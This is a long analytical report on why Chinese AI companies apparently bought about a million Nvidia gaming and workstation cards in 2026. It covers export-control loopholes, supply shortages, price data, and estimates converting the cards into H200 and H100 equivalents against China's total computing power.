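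EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called on Congress to tighten the rules before the end of the year and to investigate possible damage to national security involving Nvidia.

The purchase of a million cards suggests a weakness that such legislation could address. The rules limit the TPP of each chip but not the number of permitted cards a company may buy. Four cards with a TPP of 4,750 each have a combined TPP of 19,000, more than the roughly 15,800 of one H200. The government caps H200 exports at half of American shipments but has no such cap on the cards. In 2023, the bureau introduced performance density to address a similar problem, explaining that buyers could otherwise combine many smaller data-center chips to match a restricted one. It left gaming and workstation products out of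 that test, and Chinese companies went on to buy those products.

Nvidia's best answer is that adding up the cards' scores exaggerates what they can do together, because the cards lack the fast links of data-center chips. A lower limit would also affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. If the government required a licence for every card with a TPP above 2,400, the rule would cover the RTX 5080, a $999 gaming card.

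Supporters could avoid most of that drawback by treating rack versions of workstation cards as data-center products and leaving ordinary gaming cards alone. But companies could then go back to putting gaming cards in servers, as some already do. A limit on memory capacity might work better, because few games need close to 84 GB, while companies running large models benefit from more memory. It would also affect people who do 3D rendering and simulation.

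Much of this disagreement depends on whether a Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia card buys a Huawei chip or goes without. If it buys from Huawei, Nvidia loses a sale, its main Chinese rival benefits, and the controls deny China very little. But if it would otherwise go without, each permitted card adds to China's computing power. The shortage in 2026 supports the case for controls, since Chinese suppliers were already selling what they could make. Over several years Nvidia's argument gets stronger, because dependable demand would help Huawei and others pay for new factories. How much stronger depends largely on whether those factories can get advanced chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict.

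## Finding out why AI companies bought gaming and workstation cards

A company with billions of dollars to spend on AI would normally buy data-center chips. The usual explanation for the million gaming and workstation cards is that Chinese companies couldn't get enough data-center chips. Those chips could have come from Chinese factories, Nvidia's licensed sales or smugglers, but all three fell short in 2026, while demand was growing very fast.

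### How fast demand grew

AI companies measure their models' work in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and produce. The developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba for its Qwen models, each reported that token use in February and March 2026 was up to six or seven times the December level. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites the bank Morgan Stanley for these figures. It also puts the Chinese share of the world's token use at 5% in March 2025 and 32% a year later. It calls this a near-tripling, but a rise from 5% to 32% is more than sixfold, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

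Token use can grow faster than the need for chips, because developers keep making models more efficient and some chips had been idle for part of the day. Even so, no chipmaker can expand production nearly as fast as token use grew. Most of that growth was presumably in inference, the work that best suits desktop cards.

### Why doubling China's output was not enough

China's chip output doubled in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but a shortage can grow even when output doubles. For example, if Chinese suppliers made one million chips in a year when customers wanted two million, doubling both output and demand would increase the shortfall from one million chips to two million.

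Chipmaking equipment is one limit on output. Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it supply them to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses older machines with longer-wavelength light, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect.

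Defects are expensive when chips are large. A standard wafer has room for about 75 chips of 700 square millimetres, a typical size for an AI chip. If 80% of them work, the factory gets 60 usable chips, but if only 40% work it gets 30 and needs twice as many wafers for the same output. (The percentages are illustrations, not estimates for SMIC.)

The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them, which gives data-center chips their high memory bandwidth. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. A Chinese supplier can therefore have finished processors but lack the memory it needs to sell them as working accelerators.

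By July 2026 memory was becoming the tighter of the two limits, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence survey report. Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, wrote that the bottleneck was moving from computing power to HBM supply. A global memory shortage was likely to hold back SMIC, while the Chinese memory maker ChangXin stood to gain.

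Chinese companies can largely avoid both limits by buying Nvidia's desktop cards. TSMC makes the cards' processors in Taiwan, so they don't use SMIC's capacity, and the cards use conventional graphics memory instead of HBM. The memory shortage still raises their price.

In the survey, 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies also said they expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products over the next twelve months, up from 30%. That would still leave more than half of the money for foreign products, although Gao's headline was that companies were "ditching" Nvidia's advanced chips. The survey didn't concentrate on the internet companies that buy the most chips, so it is weak evidence about the buyers of the million cards.

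Government projects may make the shortage worse for private buyers. Gao reports a plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan, or $294 billion, on data centers over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. Those data centers will compete with ByteDance and Alibaba for the same Chinese accelerators.

### How H200 sales work in practice

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Many readers will take that to mean the chips were available from then on. In fact a sale has to pass through several stages:

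1. The US government licenses the buyer, and the US Treasury receives 25% of every sale. By May 2026 Washington had licensed roughly ten firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.
2. The buyer tells Chinese officials how many chips it needs and why.
3. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately.
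4. Chinese regulators also influence where the chips go, which may be Hong Kong instead of the mainland.

For months China let in almost no Nvidia H200s. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in May that the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200s in China. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy some. The total might be below 200,000, while a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, according to the same article.

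The first known deliveries of any size came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, out of as many as 100,000 each that the United States had cleared, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story citing two people. Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers but needed permission to deliver, so this shortage was a result of policy, unlike the shortage of Chinese chips.

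Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland and allowed them to ship the processors to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. This option is of little use because Hong Kong cannot power them, according to a Tom's Hardware headline. By a rough calculation, the remaining 180,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent, at up to 700 watts each, would draw up to 126 megawatts before cooling.

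Chinese officials held back the H200 because they feared that a flood of American processors would hurt Chinese chipmakers, and they also cited cybersecurity. They partly relented because companies were short of computing power. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

Nvidia's older and weaker H20 didn't fill the gap either. In 2025 Chinese authorities summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases, and Gao found in July 2026 that the chips were getting harder to find after Beijing urged companies not to use them.

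If the companies bought the million GPUs in the twelve months before October 2026, there were almost no licensed H200s on the mainland for about ten of those months. Companies that needed computing capacity then had to find it elsewhere.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Smugglers had been an important source of restricted chips, but in March 2026 US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Industry sources told Reuters that black-market supply then dried up. The price of a server with eight B300s in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million, or $1 million. By June the price had more than doubled in six months, according to traders quoted by the Financial Times and relayed in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The $2.8 million that Downing reported in November was for a rack, a different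 product, so it isn't comparable with these prices.

A higher price in China may mean that chips are scarce there, or that the price has risen everywhere. Comparing Chinese prices with American or official ones helps to distinguish these explanations.

| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server, China | About 4 million yuan, late 2025 | About 7 million yuan, 2026 | Up 75% |
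| B300 server, United States | About $500,000, late 2025 | About $550,000, 2026 | Up 10% |
| RTX 5090, China | Under 25,000 yuan, September 2025 | Over 50,000 yuan, October 2026 | More than doubled |
| RTX PRO 6000D, China | About 50,000 yuan, September 2025 | Reportedly doubled by October 2026 | Up about 100% |
| RTX PRO 6000, official price | About $8,500, 2025 | $16,000, August 2026 | Up nearly 90% |

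The clearest case is the B300 server, which, at 7 yuan to the dollar, cost about 14% more in China than in the United States in late 2025 and about 82% more after the crackdown. Higher production costs can't explain the wider gap, because they would have raised the American price too.

The workstation cards are much weaker evidence of a Chinese shortage. By June, Nvidia had raised the official price of the RTX PRO 6000 to 55% above its launch level, according to *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* (Liu, 2026). Nvidia then raised it to $16,000, which TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* attributes to the memory shortage. The card's Chinese version, the RTX PRO 6000D, doubled in price over roughly the same period, but most of that rise could have happened without a shortage specific to China.

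The RTX 5090 is harder to judge because the conversions and hoarding that 字母榜 described would push its price up, but higher memory prices probably contributed too.

Some companies that could no longer afford to buy B300 servers looked into renting them. Rents reached 190,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU server on a one-year contract, or about 24,000 yuan per GPU. Two months' rent for one B300 was almost as much as the October price of an RTX 5090. The B300 is far more powerful, but a company that only needed to run a small model for users had good reason to consider the RTX 5090.

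Reuters' sources also said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books because they fear US sanctions. Legal desktop cards would reduce that risk. The same fear could also lead a company to use cards owned by a rental firm instead of buying its own.

### The card that buyers first turned down

The RTX PRO 6000D is the best test of the shortage explanation, because Chinese companies could buy it in quantity in 2025 and many weren't interested. Nvidia developed it partly to replace the H20, and analysts expected strong sales. Morgan Stanley predicted in July that Nvidia would have 2 million in its pipeline, and JPMorgan expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million in the second half of the year.

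Deliveries of the card, the RTX6000D, began in mid-September, and two people with knowledge of procurement told Reuters that demand was lukewarm. Some large companies had decided not to order any. Buyers considered it expensive for what it did. In tests of samples, it was slower than the RTX 5090, which was easy to find on the grey market for less than half the price (The Standard, *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*).

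Prices and bandwidth figures support them. The RTX PRO 6000D cost about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. An H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000, about 1.6 times as much, but had nearly three times the bandwidth. A grey-market RTX 5090 had 28% more bandwidth than the RTX PRO 6000D. The RTX PRO 6000D had 84 GB of memory against the RTX 5090's 32 GB, which made it cheaper per gigabyte, but that evidently didn't persuade the buyers.

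The companies also had reason to wait, because they had not yet heard whether Nvidia would fill their H20 orders and they hoped Washington would approve the B30A. Reuters reported that this planned chip would deliver up to six times the H20's performance for twice the price.

On 17 September 2025, news broke that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX PRO 6000D and cancel their orders. The companies then told their suppliers to stop all work on the card, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*. Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of cards, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), but even that was far below the analysts' forecasts.

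The timing suggests that the card's merits were not the only factor. Two days earlier, Beijing had accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law while Chinese and American delegations were meeting in Madrid for trade talks.

By October 2026, the discontinued card's price in China had reportedly doubled, and Chinese buyers were also ordering very large numbers of the RTX PRO 5500 at $11,400 each. In 2025, companies had balked at paying $7,000 for a card with the same memory capacity and bandwidth.

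Buyers in 2025 could treat the RTX PRO 6000D as a poor bargain because they expected something better soon, but a year later they had much less reason to expect it. H20s had become scarce, few H200s had arrived, and the grey-market price of the RTX 5090 had more than doubled. Higher memory prices had also made every comparable card more expensive.

### Whether the 2025 instruction still applied

In the corrected coverage, Beijing's order to stop buying Nvidia chips concerns only the RTX PRO 6000D, which removes much of the apparent conflict with a purchase of a million Nvidia cards. The Financial Times first wrote that the regulator had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word "all", according to a correction from Bloomberg Government.

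The reports also describe an instruction to the country's biggest technology companies. Server makers and small cloud companies may never have received it, and could have bought cards and rented out the computing power, even to the companies that had received it.

It is unclear whether the regulator ever lifted its instruction. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the decision wasn't public, so a withdrawal could easily have been private too. China Money Network lists the RTX PRO 6000D among the chips the large companies were acquiring in 2026. If that is right, either the regulator had relaxed the instruction, the companies had disregarded it, or they were getting the cards through others. It seems more likely that the regulator relaxed the instruction than that the companies openly defied it, since they depend on Beijing's goodwill and had obeyed promptly in 2025.

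A change of policy in September 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A different Chinese agency had stopped purchases of the RTX PRO 6000D, a nearly identical card, a year earlier, so Beijing had no lasting objection to this type of card. But the approval came too late to explain most of the million purchases, and the RTX PRO 5500 could not have been among the cards bought.

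The 2025 instruction probably applied only to one model and to certain large buyers, so companies could still have bought gaming cards and other workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5000. Beijing also required approval for imports of compliant Nvidia chips, but distributors may already have brought gaming cards into the country for ordinary retail sale. Nobody has published how many of the million cards went through that approval process.

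### Software and price as other explanations

Chinese companies might also have bought these cards because they prefer Nvidia's software or because desktop cards are cheap. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a model to a Huawei chip can require rewriting and retesting parts of it. That is a good reason to choose Nvidia over a Chinese supplier, but it doesn't explain why they would choose a desktop card over an H200, since both run CUDA.

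Price could explain that choice. In the United States, a B300 server at $550,000 works out at about $240 for each gigabyte of GPU memory, against $167 for an RTX PRO 6000 at its August price. The workstation card is cheaper, yet American cloud companies still buy data-center chips in huge numbers because of their speed and their fast links. (For gaming cards the comparison is less fair, because Nvidia's licence for its GeForce software restricts data-center use.)

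The price gap is much wider in China. At 7 million yuan, a B300 server costs about 3,000 yuan per gigabyte of GPU memory, while an RTX PRO 6000D at double its original price costs about 1,200 yuan per gigabyte. Data-center chips cost about 2.6 times as much per gigabyte as workstation cards in China, compared with 1.4 times in the United States. These ratios are rough, because the prices come from different months and a server contains more than GPUs. They still suggest that price and shortage are largely the same explanation, because scarcity made data-center chips so expensive in China that desktop cards became a sensible purchase for work American companies would usually run on better chips.

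## Converting a million cards into computing power

The H200 is a convenient unit for measuring desktop cards because it is the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Dividing a card's rating by the H200's and multiplying by a million gives the equivalent number of H200s. The rating is hard to choose because desktop cards fall short of the H200 by different amounts in arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity.

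### A worked example

The RTX 5090D, a gaming card that Nvidia slowed down for China, makes a good example. The H200 has the same computing speed as the older H100, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips. That speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, without sparsity. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion for the RTX 5090D, which has to be halved to remove sparsity and halved again to convert from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers:

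2,375 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 594

Arithmetic: 594 ÷ 1,979 = 0.30

Memory bandwidth, in GB a second: 1,792 ÷ 4,800 = 0.37

Memory capacity, in GB: 32 ÷ 141 = 0.23

On paper, a million RTX 5090Ds therefore equal 300,000 H200s in arithmetic, 370,000 in bandwidth and 230,000 in memory. Each figure compares a different specification, so the range isn't a margin of error. People who skip the two halvings get 2,375 ÷ 1,979, or 1.2, and wrongly conclude that a gaming card is faster than an H200.

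Arithmetic speed usually limits training and the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt, while memory bandwidth limits the second stage, when it generates the answer. Nvidia had this second stage in mind when it gave the H200 more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Memory capacity affects which models fit on a chip and how many users it can serve at once.

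The arithmetic ratio of 0.30 overstates the gaming card's speed in training. A chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total, which it can keep in 16 bits or, for more precision, 32. Training normally uses 32-bit totals, and Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they use them. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on training a small model with gaming cards, lists the standard RTX 5090 at 419 trillion 8-bit operations a second with 32-bit totals. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card without the half-speed limit, reaches 1,008 trillion. If the RTX 5090D has the half-speed limit too, its ratio falls to 0.15, and a million cards equal 150,000 H200s.

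Using shorter numbers raises the ratio again. The RTX 5090D has special hardware for 4-bit arithmetic and the H200 doesn't, so the ratio could reach 0.60 for a model that works well in 4 bits. Measured gains are much smaller than such calculations imply, though. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and found that switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raised its output by 58%, although the card's arithmetic is theoretically eight times as fast in 4 bits. The switch also lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by about two percentage points.

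### How the mix of models changes the total

The same divisions for the other candidate cards give these fractions of an H200:

| Card | 8-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic with 32-bit totals | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| RTX 5090D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
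| RTX PRO 5000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| RTX PRO 6000D | At most 0.30 | At most 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The RTX PRO 6000D's arithmetic speed is an upper limit inferred from the US export threshold. The 32-bit column assumes that Nvidia restricts all its gaming cards in the same way and doesn't restrict its workstation cards.

Since the real mix of models is unknown, the next table converts four invented mixes into H200s, using the ordinary 8-bit figure for arithmetic.

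| A million cards made up of | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080s only | 230,000 | 200,000 | 110,000 |
| 70% RTX 5080, 20% RTX 5090D V2, 10% RTX PRO 6000D | 250,000 | 230,000 | 170,000 |
| Half RTX 5090D V2, half RTX PRO 6000D | 300,000 | 290,000 | 380,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000Ds only | 300,000 | 290,000 | 600,000 |

The total arithmetic speed varies little with the mix of cards, because US rules cap it and Nvidia builds its best permitted cards right up to the cap. Total memory varies more than fivefold, because the rules don't limit capacity. It is therefore possible to estimate roughly how much training the cards could do without knowing the mix, but the mix makes an enormous difference for large AI models, where memory matters most.

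### What the paper figure leaves out

A million cards can't pool their speed and memory without loss, mainly because the links between them are slow, so adding up their ratings overstates their combined power. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between data-center chips, carries 900 GB a second for each H200, both directions combined. Desktop cards exchange data through PCIe, a computer's ordinary slot connection, at a theoretical 128 GB a second.

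Gaming cards get less than that in practice, because Nvidia's software blocks direct transfers between them and sends the data through the computer's main memory. Luo and colleagues measured 31.5 GB a second one way between two cards. The rate fell to about 15 GB a second when all eight cards in a server combined their results, and to about 9 GB a second across three servers. Modified drivers roughly doubled these rates, but Nvidia doesn't support them, and a company running thousands of cards may not want to depend on them.

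The slow links matter more when cards have little memory, because companies must split a model across more cards. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fits on five H200s but needs 21 cards with 32 GB of memory or 28 with 24 GB. These counts exclude memory for working data.

Comparing total memory also understates the gap in how many users each chip can serve. Each conversation uses some of the memory left over after the model is loaded. A 70-billion-parameter model leaves 14 GB free on an RTX PRO 6000D and 71 GB on an H200. The RTX PRO 6000D has 60% of the H200's memory but room for only about a fifth as many conversations of the same length.

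The conversion leaves out electricity use. The RTX 5090 family draws up to 575 watts per card, so a million cards could draw 575 megawatts. The 300,000 H200s that match their arithmetic would need 210 megawatts, at 700 watts each. China has enough electricity for the million cards. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24,000 megawatts of data-center capacity in the country, and the cards would take about 2.4% of that before cooling. Inference also uses less than the maximum. In tests by Knoop and Holtmann, a single RTX 5090 drew between 309 and 390 watts.

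The cards look less wasteful of power when compared with Chinese chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to *Huawei Horinger* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.9 for the RTX 5090D, though the Huawei figure covers whole servers and networking while the Nvidia figure covers only the card.

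Cooling is more difficult because many gaming cards have thick coolers that blow hot air around inside the case. This works for one card in a desktop computer but works badly for eight packed into a server.

There don't seem to be any published failure rates for gaming cards in large clusters, but a job that uses more cards will be interrupted more often even if each card is just as reliable. If each card or chip fails once in five years (43,800 hours) on average, a training job on 3,000 H200s would lose a chip about every 15 hours, and the same job on 10,000 RTX 5090Ds would lose a card about every 4.4 hours. Each failure can stop the whole job and send it back to its last saved state. The gap would be wider if gaming cards also fail more often than data-center chips, as most engineers would expect.

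### What happens in training and inference

The best published test of training on these cards is by Luo and colleagues, who trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on RTX 5090s. They chose gaming cards partly because policy and cost put newer data-center chips out of reach. By their accounting, an RTX 5090 also delivers about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a rented H200. The training took 17.6 days and used about $6,900 of computing time.

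A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because memory must hold corrections and running averages as well as the model itself. By that rule, even this small model would fill a 32 GB card. The team split each copy of the model across two cards and ran twelve copies in parallel on 24 cards. Each card sustained 238 trillion operations a second, a very good result at about 73% of the theoretical maximum for that mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit work.

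The team then moved to 96 cards and split the model across four. Speed per card fell to 192 trillion, so four times as many cards did 3.2 times as much work. Part of that loss would occur on any hardware, because the team kept the amount of data in each training step the same, which left each card less to do between exchanges. H200s would probably have lost less speed, because they exchange data much faster.

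These results fit the accounts of ByteDance and other companies training small models on desktop chips, but they are weak evidence about large models. DeepSeek's V3 has over 300 times as many parameters, and training a model that size would take thousands of cards exchanging data constantly, often in ways that the Tsinghua researchers avoided because their links were too slow. The 19% loss on 96 cards therefore can't be used to estimate the loss on 10,000.

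Inference avoids most of this if the model fits on one card. Knoop and Holtmann tested what happens when two RTX 5090s share a model instead:

| Task | One card, tokens a second | Two cards sharing a model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, long documents | 411 | 530 | Up 29% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, long documents | 346 | 393 | Up 14% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, short questions, 64 at once | 4,678 | 4,466 | Down 5% |
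| 8-billion-parameter model, switching between specialised versions, 64 at once | 1,683 | 1,492 | Down 11% |

Two separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one on each card, would have produced up to 822 tokens a second on the long documents, so sharing one copy between the cards lost more than a third of the available speed. On the short questions, adding the second card reduced the speed. An operator with a model of this size would do better to run a separate copy on every card and leave the cards unconnected. Used that way, a million cards would come reasonably close to their theoretical computing power.

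But models this small are far weaker than the best ones Chinese companies offer. A model that needs 21 cards has to be split across them. Workstation cards have more memory, so fewer are needed. Both sets of measurements come from unrestricted RTX 5090s, so the Chinese versions would do somewhat worse on work that depends on arithmetic, and the RTX 5090D V2 would also generate answers more slowly.

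### Rebuilt gaming cards

Some Chinese workshops solve the cooling problem by rebuilding the cards. They move the GPU and memory from a gaming card to a new server board with a slimmer cooler that pushes air straight out of the back, so a server can hold more cards. Rebuilding doesn't change the chip's arithmetic speed or its links, so a rebuilt card counts the same as the original in the conversion to H200s.

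The practice predates the RTX 5090. One factory took apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming chips in December 2023, over four times as many as in November, according to a Financial Times report on makeshift clusters relayed by AI Business. RTX 4090s were among the most popular. The buyers were public enterprises and small AI labs that hadn't stockpiled better chips before the US restrictions. Nvidia said that taking gaming cards apart was not a viable way to build data-center clusters.

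By 2025 the workshops had moved on to the RTX 5090, Nvidia's new flagship. Nasir's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* described rebuilt cards called "RTX 5090 Turbo", and TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* covered a video of the process from the Chinese video site Bilibili. In September 2026, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* reported that the card's cheapest American listings were above $5,000.

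Tom's Hardware made the largest claim on 24 October 2026, estimating from a leaked video that such workshops convert thousands of cards a day. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a short summary of that story, cautions that the estimate rests on leaked footage. It adds that Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090 and that custom versions now started at $8,500.

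The video, particularly alongside the earlier reports, is fair evidence that the workshops exist and work on an industrial scale, but it is poor evidence for the daily number. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 a day, or 730,000 a year, and 3,000 a day would exceed the reported purchase of a million gaming and workstation cards in a year. The factory of December 2023 managed about 130 a day, so 2,000 would take about fifteen factories like it. That isn't impossible after three years of rising demand, but a film of one production line can't show how many others there are or how many days they run. If Nvidia has stopped production, the workshops can't keep up such a rate for long.

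Rebuilding also adds another way to count one GPU twice, first as a gaming card and then as a server card.

A few sellers claim to add memory as well. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports on a card listed for under $4,000. Tripling the memory would raise it from 0.23 to 0.68 of an H200's. But the seller was asking 65% of the price of an unmodified card, which is strange for a card with more memory. An online listing also doesn't prove that anyone received a working card, so it is safer to assume 32 GB.

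### Comparing the cards with China's total computing power

Researchers usually state a country's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines these by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The H200 has the same rated speed, so the earlier result also applies here, and a million RTX 5090Ds are 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the cards keep running totals in 32-bit precision, the figure is 150,000. Both figures are much larger than the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

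Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged smuggling cases and put that at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. This implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million if only the uncertainty about smuggling is included.

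A later figure from the same group agrees fairly well. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China (*Geopolitics of AI*). The April report implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of which is 2.2 million.

Other methods give lower totals. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a Chinese industry conference for 788 exaflops in June 2025 and an IDC projection of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, here with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion such operations a second, so the projection equals roughly 1.05 million H100s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses demand to estimate that Chinese AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.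 It assumes that operators use their inference chips 55% of the time, which raises the figure to 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training, for a minimum of around 558,000.

| Estimate of China's total | H100-equivalents | A million RTX 5090Ds as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) | 16% (11% to 20%) |
| IDC projection cited by Tao, end of 2025 | About 1.05 million | 29% |
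| ChinaTalk, minimum needed to meet demand | About 558,000 | 54% |

Epoch's estimate is the best to use because it includes smuggled chips, which official statistics probably miss, and gives a range. The ChinaTalk figure is a minimum, so the share based on it is at most 54%. All three shares halve if the cards keep running totals in 32-bit precision.

Even Epoch's total may be too low by now. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that is at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch's median but inside its range. If the reported year is right, the companies also bought most of the million cards after the period Epoch's estimate covers, and other chips kept arriving in that time.

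A share of 10% to 20% on paper is a substantial addition for a single year, but its value depends on what the cards are used for. It is probably a fair estimate for running small and medium-sized models. The cards add much less for training the largest models, though nobody has published a test that would show how much. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the Horinger site as one of the largest in China. The site has barely a quarter of the cards' combined computing power, but it would be far more useful for training the largest models because Huawei built it around linked servers.

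Chinese companies have also been able to train large models in data centers abroad, which Epoch's total leaves out. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post in October, puts the capacity they rent there at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than three times the nominal computing power of a million RTX 5090Ds. The same forecast had that capacity reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it was made before the United States restricted such rentals in November.

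## Reconciling the figure with Nvidia's falling market share

On the day the million-card story came out, Reuters also reported IDC's estimate that Nvidia's share of China's data-center AI accelerators fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026. Both reports can be true, although they seem to conflict. How to reconcile them depends on whether IDC counted gaming and workstation cards as accelerators. IDC has not said, but it probably counted at least some of them, because Nvidia sold so few other chips to China in this period.

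### IDC's counts for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 figures below come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), and most of the 2026 figures come from TechNode, both relaying Reuters. Where they give only a percentage, the table converts it into a number of chips.

| Supplier | 2025 | Share | January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
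| Huawei | About 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 80,000 | 2% | About 60,000 | 3% |
| All others, including the American company AMD | About 420,000 | 10% | About 385,000 | 19% |
| Total | About 4 million | | 2.008 million | |

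The 2026 figures are well supported for numbers from an unpublished report. 劉 gives a total of 2.008 million, made up of 991,000 GPUs, down 26% from a year earlier, and 1.016 million other accelerators, up nearly 80%. 字母榜 gives the same total and the same number of non-GPU chips. A reporter for Southern Metropolis Daily also saw IDC's data, and the resulting article, *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), has the same counts for Nvidia and Huawei as Reuters. It is also the source of the exact figure for T-Head.

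劉 and 字母榜 report that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon ship about 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, which would be 965,000 chips, but the four companies' individual figures add up to about 885,000, or 87%. The 95% may cover only Chinese suppliers. The discrepancy doesn't affect Nvidia's number, but it is a reason to treat the split between GPUs and other chips as approximate.
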